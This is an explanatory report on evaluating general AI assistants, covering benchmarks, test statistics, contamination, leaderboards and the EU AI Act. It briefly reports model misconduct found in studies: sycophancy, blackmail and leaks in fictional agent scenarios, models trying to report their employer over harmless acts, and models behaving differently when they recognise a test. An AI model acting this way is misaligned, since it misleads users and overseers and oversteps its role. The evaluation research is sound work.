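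Outsiders can rarely investigate such causes because they lack the training records and usually the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few companies hold most data on real use, and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. Public datasets exist, but they contain more casual use. In a pilot project, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude's users. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the results independently.

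## Why general assistants need broad testing

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. Adding one afterwards is much easier than knowing which other tests are missing. General assistants need broad testing because good scores on a few tests are weak evidence about behavior those tests don't cover.

### The argument

The argument has five steps, and experiments could prove some of them wrong.

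1. A developer can test a single-task model on its one task. (True almost by definition.)
2. Nobody can write a complete list of tasks for a general assistant. (This follows from an interface that accepts any text, and records of use support it.)
3. Post-training changes an assistant's behaviour on requests unlike its training examples. (Empirical.)
4. Training that improves one measure can make another worse. (Empirical.)
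5. Good scores on a few tests therefore do not justify claims about other tasks and qualities. (The conclusion.)

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, use examples from policing to contrast single-purpose and general models. The developer of a face-matching system decides what counts as a correct answer before training begins, and can then calculate an error rate and compare it between ethnic groups. Such systems have still failed badly, but people could measure the failures. A general model might summarise a witness statement and then assess how urgent a child protection referral is. A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true, so there is no single error rate to calculate. Testing the model's summaries also reveals little about how well it assesses referrals.

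Before ChatGPT was released, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that whole areas of a model's competence can stay unknown until someone happens to type an input that brings them out. One of their examples was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on a fine-tuned GPT-3. Players found that they could get it to discuss any topic, so building the product for one purpose had not limited what the model could do.

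They also asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should do. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. When the prompt included race, the model's false-alarm rate was about 2.2 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. A developer who tested only translation and arithmetic would have missed both the ability and the bias.

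*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from the Center for Research on Foundation Models, said that products built on a shared model inherit its defects. A fault that the model's developer misses can therefore appear in many companies' products.

These early warnings were mostly about what pretraining produces. Evidence about post-training came later, from cases such as the mathematics training that made models more willing to answer harmful requests and the training on insecure code that made GPT-4o misbehave broadly. These cases prove that side effects happen but don't establish how common they are.

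The conclusion also requires that nobody can predict the untested qualities from the tested ones, an assumption the five steps leave out. If all of an assistant's qualities rose and fell together, testing a few of them would be enough.

### What 300 good answers can show

Testing is demanding even for one quality. Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts independently and at random from real use, and the assistant handles all of them well. If it fails on a proportion p of such prompts, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

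$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The assistant could therefore still fail almost 1% of the time, or about 10,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. For larger samples, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so the tester would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure to lower it to one in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester misses half of them, the 1% limit doubles to about 2%.

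The limit applies only to the mixture of prompts the tester sampled. In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, data analysis made up 0.4% of messages to ChatGPT. A random sample of 300 messages would contain no data analysis about 30% of the time (0.996³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30), and otherwise usually one or two examples. An assistant that failed every data analysis request but no others would therefore have a fair chance of a perfect score.

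A tester would need 300 prompts per category, or 7,200 in all, to get the 1% limit for each of that study's 24 categories, and those prompts would test only one quality. No number of ordinary chat prompts would provide a statistical limit on how often the same model fails when it works as an agent.

### The case that a few scores are enough

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so testers could avoid much of this testing. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

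Researchers use principal component analysis to find out how many separate abilities might lie behind such scores. The method looks for the weighted average of the tests that accounts for as much as possible of the difference between models. It then looks for a second one, unrelated to the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If one component were enough, the scores would follow

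$$z_{ij} \approx w_j\, g_i$$

where z_ij is model i's score on test j, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The number g_i is the model's general level, and w_j is how strongly test j depends on it. The variance explained is the share of the differences in scores that this product reproduces.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to 77 base models and standard tests, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. A formula fitted only to weaker models also predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from its scores on simple tests. This strongly supports the objection, because operating software looks very different from answering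 exam questions.

Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind the index in 2025, when it had 39 benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance, the second was of borderline significance, and the rest looked like noise. The first component's share was lower than in Ruan's study, possibly because these benchmarks were more varied and included video and computer use.

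Part of the agreement between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks, but the 39 models dated from 2019 to 2025, and a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test. The agreement still holds among recent systems, however. According to *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), scores on other benchmarks put newer systems in the right order 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

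A few good benchmarks may therefore be enough to show roughly how capable a new model is, but they are less useful for predicting its result on a particular test. With a correlation of 0.73, models' rankings on one test account for only about half the variation in their rankings on another (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

The reason the scores correlate also matters, and Epoch AI's 2025 analysis describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Finished models would show much the same correlations in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Claude models, which scored high on it, were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and this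 fits what Anthropic was thought to prioritise.

If scores on two tests are correlated only because developers work on both, training aimed at one can break the correlation. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues made Tülu 3 better at following constraints on its writing but worse at general answers. Correlations across finished models are a poor guide to how an update will change a single model.

### Does good conduct follow the same factor?

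Most of the tests in these analyses measure ability, but many of the failures that worry people concern honesty, safety or reliability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether these qualities improve with ability. They scored the ability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of the models' results on 12 standard tests, which explained 71% of the variance. They then correlated these scores with results on safety tests. A positive number in the table means that more capable models tended to behave better.

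| Test | What earns a good score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

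About half of the safety tests in the study mostly tracked ability, so they added little information beyond the ability score. But the more capable models, which knew more about ethics, were also more sycophantic. Anyone who took a few high ability scores as a sign of less sycophancy would have been wrong.

The best evidence for a single factor in conduct comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 newer models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty, manipulation and acceptance of correction. One component explained 60% of the variance. It was positively related to every behaviour except self-preservation, to which it had almost no relation. It also correlated at 0.72 with Epoch AI's index across the 19 models with both scores. Petrova and Burden suggest that future evaluations might need only a few well-chosen behaviours,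 though they point out that nobody could have known this without first measuring all 37.

This study tested fewer models than behaviours, so the result may not be stable. The models also differed greatly in quality, with pass rates from 43% to 90%. Jagadeesh and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between alignment tests among OpenAI's own models. The two studies used different tests, but a general factor should also be easier to see among good and bad models from nine developers than among similar models from one. A developer choosing between two versions of its own model faces a situation more like the OpenAI comparison.

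A common factor also describes how models differ rather than how well each one does, so correlations cannot reveal a weakness that all models share. Robustness to adversarial prompts was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best overall, averaged 4.88 out of 5 on safety but 4.03 on robustness.

Other work finds several separate factors. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. The first of the three was how strictly a model refuses requests. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on a test of answering harmless ones that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated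 to strictness. A single safety score would hide both this and the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The same study supports the objection in another way, because the questions within a benchmark are highly repetitive. About ten questions, chosen one at a time in light of the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate its full score on several of the benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. Testers can therefore save a great deal by asking fewer questions about each quality. Dropping whole qualities is much riskier. (These ten questions estimate a benchmark score, so they do not get round the limits on detecting rare failures.)

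Results for agents are even more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the worst at recognising harmless records as harmless. Its high safety ranking may partly reflect incompetence, because that benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

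In the same study, scores on knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success at customer service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team added newer models, but the margin of error is wide enough that the change could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety when given dangerous tools.

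These studies used different tests and models, so their figures are hard to compare. But the relation between ability and conduct ranges from strongly positive to clearly negative, depending on the kind of conduct. Until researchers can explain this variation, developers have to test each important kind of conduct directly and retest it in new models.

### The case against general tests

Other critics think broad suites are presented as covering more than they do. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare them to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, including one for carrots and one for things that can tickle you, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

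Raji's team uses two main examples: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. GLUE's designers informally surveyed their colleagues, received 30 task proposals, and narrowed these down partly for practical reasons such as licensing and file formats. No theory of language implied that the remaining tasks would together measure general language understanding. Raji's team argues that adding more tasks cannot solve this problem.

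Averaging scores across tasks is also a problem, because the same score can mean different things on different tasks. Raji and colleagues cite an earlier critic's point that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which wild mushrooms to eat. They recommend using benchmarks for concrete tasks in a known context, and studying broader behaviour with other methods, such as audits, error analysis and adversarial testing.

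Later papers apply this criticism to assistants. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue that systems designed to be open-ended leave testers with vague targets such as "general intelligence", and that evaluation cannot be "one size fits all". *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes that evaluators first establish what matters to the people who will use and oversee a system. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes 28 deployments in which benchmark scores did not match real usefulness. It recommends that evaluators study how people's own abilities change as they use AI, since a tutoring system can give excellent answers while its students learn little.

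Critics are right that a suite of 50 tests measures only performance on those tests, and that averaging the scores does not measure generality. A housing charity that wants an assistant to advise tenants would learn more by having a lawyer mark its answers to 300 real questions about leases than by reading a long table of benchmark scores.

But testing only the intended use can also miss problems. The charity's tenants may ask about debt, illness or a violent partner, just as AI Dungeon's players went beyond fantasy. The company that trains the model cannot test every use either, because it does not know what its customers will build. Weidinger and colleagues, who favour testing in context, acknowledge that case-by-case methods rarely scale.

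The two kinds of testing serve different purposes, so an organisation that needs one usually needs the other. A developer can test widely for faults that every product would inherit, such as dishonesty or vulnerability to adversarial prompts, and each customer can test its own use in depth. Broad testing is then a search for faults, which can be worthwhile even if it never covers everything. Raji's team similarly describes well-used benchmarks as "surveying a landscape" instead of winning a contest. The search works best when the tests differ, so a developer with 20 mathematics benchmarks and none for sycophancy would gain more from adding a sycophancy test than another mathematics test.

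Some failures will be too rare or too unexpected for any test before release to catch. Weidinger and colleagues compare this to medicine, where regulators require trials before approving a drug and collect reports of side effects afterwards. Reports to a US database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Health authorities then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17.

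## What broad test suites measure and what they miss

HELM, a test suite from Stanford, was an early attempt to test many language models on many tasks under the same conditions. Older suites such as GLUE were mostly collections of datasets with one score each, usually for accuracy. For HELM, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues first mapped out the tasks and qualities that matter, then chose which ones to test and listed what they had left out (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022).

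### HELM's grid

HELM's grid pairs 16 core scenarios with seven qualities. Each scenario is a task with one kind of text, such as summarising news articles. The qualities are accuracy, calibration, robustness (whether accuracy holds up after changes such as typos), fairness (whether it holds up after changes such as a switch of dialect), bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team measured 98 of the 112 combinations and added 26 scenarios for narrower concerns such as disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text.

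Before HELM, developers chose their own tests. The average model had results for 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models shared no tests. Liang's team ran 30 models from 12 organisations with the same prompts, each containing five worked examples, and raised the average to 96.0%. The runs cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

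An instruction-tuned OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, ranked first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. An instruction-tuned Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters was in the top three for each, alongside a base model ten times its size. Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning seems to bring a broad set of advantages. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because they counted only these two as large instruction-tuned models, and both differed from the others in ways their developers had not disclosed. The worked examples in the prompts helped the base models, so the gap would probably have been wider without them.

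Measuring several qualities revealed problems that accuracy scores hid. On a test of questions about stories, small changes to the text lowered the 530-billion-parameter base model's score from 72.6% to 38.9%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, text-davinci-002 was by far the most accurate model, but when a question didn't contain enough information to answer, its responses tended to reflect common prejudices.

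Scores also depended heavily on question format. OPT, a Meta base model, got 79.1% on HellaSwag when it rated each possible ending separately. When the endings appeared together as a multiple-choice question, it got 30.2%, close to guessing.

HELM's core scenarios covered only English. Stanford's successors to HELM are smaller. HELM Lite has ten scenarios, and HELM Capabilities, released in 2025, has five. Evaluators of the newest models now rely more on composite indexes, tests based on paid work, and automated audits of behaviour.

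### Composite indexes

A composite index combines several tests into one number. One of the best known is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company. Version 5, released in October, is a weighted average of nine tests. The table gives the best score on each test at launch. An Elo rating is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, so it isn't a percentage.

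| Test | Weight | Size | What the model does | Best at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 tasks | Produces files for long business projects | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1812 Elo) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 tasks | Changes code in real software projects | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 tasks | Carries out scientific computing work | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
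| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 questions | Recalls facts or admits ignorance | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 tasks | Works through a command line | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 questions | Solves research-level physics problems | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 questions | Answers expert questions in many fields | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |
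| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 tasks | Operates simulated business software | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 tasks | Answers questions about long documents | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |

Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but six models each came first on at least one test. By late November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 65 points.

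Programs mark some of the tests and language models mark others. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis draws its judges from panels of three models made by different companies, to reduce any bias towards models from a judge's own family. Several tests use strict marking. For example, an answer on GDP.pdf must meet every criterion for its task, and a model that breaks a safeguard in AutomationBench-AA scores zero for that task.

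The index is much broader in subject matter than in the qualities it measures. Most of it is in English, with separate scores for other languages and speech. None of its nine tests measures sycophancy or resembles the everyday advice and editing that make up much of ChatGPT's use. One component measures how often a model makes up facts instead of admitting ignorance, but its weight is only 5%, so cutting that rate from 50% to 10% would add just two points to the total.

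A model's score also depends on the setting used in the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, where each task cost about a tenth as much. A company that chooses a model for its high-effort score and then runs it at low effort to save money may get a much weaker assistant than it expected.

Separate subject scores can show strengths that an overall score doesn't. When GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index, it scored 166 overall to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new overall record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

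### Tests of paid work

Another way to make a test broad is to sample tasks from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, chosen from the industries that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

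Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that people had already completed, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is accepted. The majority verdict is reliable, with 94.4% agreement among evaluators.

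The best rate at launch, in October 2025, was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe (2026) discusses these figures in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

Better models explain much of this rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but the test conditions also changed. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. In the July tests, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised the work so that the first could revise it. These changes make the test more like real use, since a business would also try to get good work out of a model.

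Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. The center set the judge's threshold to match human verdicts on four earlier agents, then tried the judge on two new models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress, but it greatly overstated how much work clients would accept. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, but current agents are weak at using 3D software.

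Even a good sample of paid projects leaves out much of a job. RLI excludes physical work, projects that take a long time to evaluate, and work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in RLI, GDPval and a similar test are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but a high score would not mean that AI can do a whole job.

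Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met about 65% of the criteria on average. A month later, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its own index, and neither met the standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't represent office work in general, but the results show that a model can lead a broad index and still fall short in a particular workplace.

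Evaluators also disagree about which jobs a broad test should include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design and cybersecurity. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection would be much more useful to an investor who follows the leading models than to a housing charity.

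### Automated audits of behaviour

Indexes and tests of paid work mostly measure whether a model can do a task, while automated audits look for bad conduct. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model as an auditor. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and the auditor plays the user, makes up the results of any software tools the tested model uses, and adapts its approach over many turns. Another model reads the transcript and scores the tested model on behaviors such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests.

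In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall misconduct score, slightly below GPT-5's. Some of the transcripts are more interesting than the scores because they show a few models trying to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. These models seem to have followed the pattern of a whistleblowing story without weighing whether anyone was being hurt.

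An audit like this can explore far more situations than people could write by hand, so it is well suited to searching for unknown faults. It is less suited to measuring how often they occur, because the auditor deliberately tries to find them. A fault that appears in 5% of audits may be much rarer in ordinary use. The results also depend on the researcher's descriptions and on the judge, which can miss or misread bad behaviour, so scores from audits with different scenarios or judges are hard to compare.

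### Whether a test measures what it claims

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. This is easy to establish for a spelling test but hard for a test of "reasoning", because nobody can observe reasoning directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, explains several ways to check. One is to see whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the quality, which is called content validity. Another is to compare the results with those of other tests, since they should agree more closely with tests of the same quality than with tests of different ones.

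Two mathematics tests should rank models similarly; otherwise, at least one of them is probably measuring something else. They should also agree more closely with each other than with a reading test, or their agreement doesn't show that they measure mathematics in particular. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) builds these two requirements into a statistical model, in which each score depends on a hidden ability and on errors specific to the test.

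Many benchmarks don't meet much simpler standards. Only 16% of the studies in the 2025 review used statistical tests to compare models. In October 2026, Epoch AI published verdicts on eight benchmarks. It verified one, called three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch chose which benchmarks to review, so these proportions may not be typical.

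The lack of statistics matters because some tests are small. Suppose we treat the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 as a random sample of similar work. The 95% margin of error for a score of 67% is then

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{66}} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11 percentage points either way. Running each task three times, as Artificial Analysis does, reduces the luck in each attempt but doesn't add new kinds of task. Two models that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely than this, but a lead of two or three points may still mean little.

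The remedies take fairly little work. A benchmark's designers can define the quality they want to measure, explain why the tasks represent it, and publish margins of error. They can also check scores against an outcome people care about, as the Center for AI Safety did when it compared its AI judge with human evaluators.

### Contamination and private tests

Public test questions can end up in training data and make scores badly misleading. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrated this by deliberately training small, old models, including versions of GPT-2, on the test questions from HELM Lite. The models reached the top of the rankings but still performed poorly on other material. HELM Lite's ten varied scenarios did not prevent this, because the answers to all ten were public.

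Few developers would cheat so openly, and a more common worry is that they train on material resembling a test. The data supplier Mercor wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval and compared models' scores on these with their scores on the original tasks.

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's new tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
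| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |

The drop alone doesn't prove that models had trained for GDPval, because the new tasks may be harder. But a general increase in difficulty would not explain why Fable 5 came last of these five on the public tasks and first on the new ones. Training on GDPval-like data could have raised the other models' public scores, though the new tasks may also demand different skills.

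The usual remedy for training on test questions is to keep the questions or answers secret. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of the Artificial Analysis index, and RLI keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. Secrecy makes training on the exact questions much harder, but outsiders then can't check the questions for errors.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a further concern about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models. Such a company has a financial interest in good relations with its customers. Its experts may also prefer answers like those they wrote for training, which would favour models trained on its data. Scale AI and Mercor both sell training data and rank models. This is a good reason to want some private tests run by organisations that sell nothing to the developers, though it is not evidence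 that either company has biased its results.

### Selective reporting

A leaderboard can mislead even if every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

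Random error makes some versions look better than they are, so the best measured score tends to be too high. If the ratings of ten identical models had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 15 points above the true value on average. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

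Part of a gain that large would probably come from real differences between the versions, and choosing the best version of a product is normal. But companies that weren't offered private testing couldn't do the same, and readers didn't know how many versions had been tested to get a score. The researchers also submitted several versions themselves and found that a company can gain even when its versions are identical. They recommend a public limit on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. Developers who run their own tests can likewise choose which results to include in a launch announcement. Testing every model independently on the same set, as HELM does, partly addresses these problems.

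### Marks for guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so admitting ignorance never scores higher than guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models still make things up partly because developers train them to do well on such tests.

When OpenAI announced the paper, it gave an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini but also gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

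| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although most people would rather use the other model.

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can then expect

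$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, and zero from declining. The two are equal when p = t, so answering pays only if the model is more than t confident. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. With t = 0.5 it costs one point, and the SimpleQA results would become −51 for o4-mini and −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

Kalai and colleagues want this change in the main benchmarks, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence while popular leaderboards continued to reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by including a penalty for made-up answers in its index, but the other eight tests in the index don't similarly reward admitting ignorance.

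### Tests that models recognise

Capable models can often detect when they are being tested. They may then behave better than in real use, or worse, as Hsu and Arnesen found. Nobody has a general estimate of how large this effect is, because it varies with the model and the test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, record when a model's output mentions being tested, and compare test results with those from real use. These steps don't give certainty, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

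### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its breadth. The model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". European Commission guidelines add a rough threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with more computation than this would not count if it could only transcribe speech, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

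The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested their models and the results, with some exemptions for open-source models. It specifically requires evaluation, including adversarial testing, only for models with "systemic risk", meaning their most advanced capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. The law presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate other models, based partly on how many tasks they can do without further training and how readily they learn new ones.

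A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signatories must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and look for other systemic risks. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a fixed list of benchmarks isn't enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

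Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the evaluation duties concern only large-scale harm. The systemic-risk rules do not require the developer of a general-purpose model to test whether the model summarises a lease correctly or gives sensible tax advice. The Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and policing.
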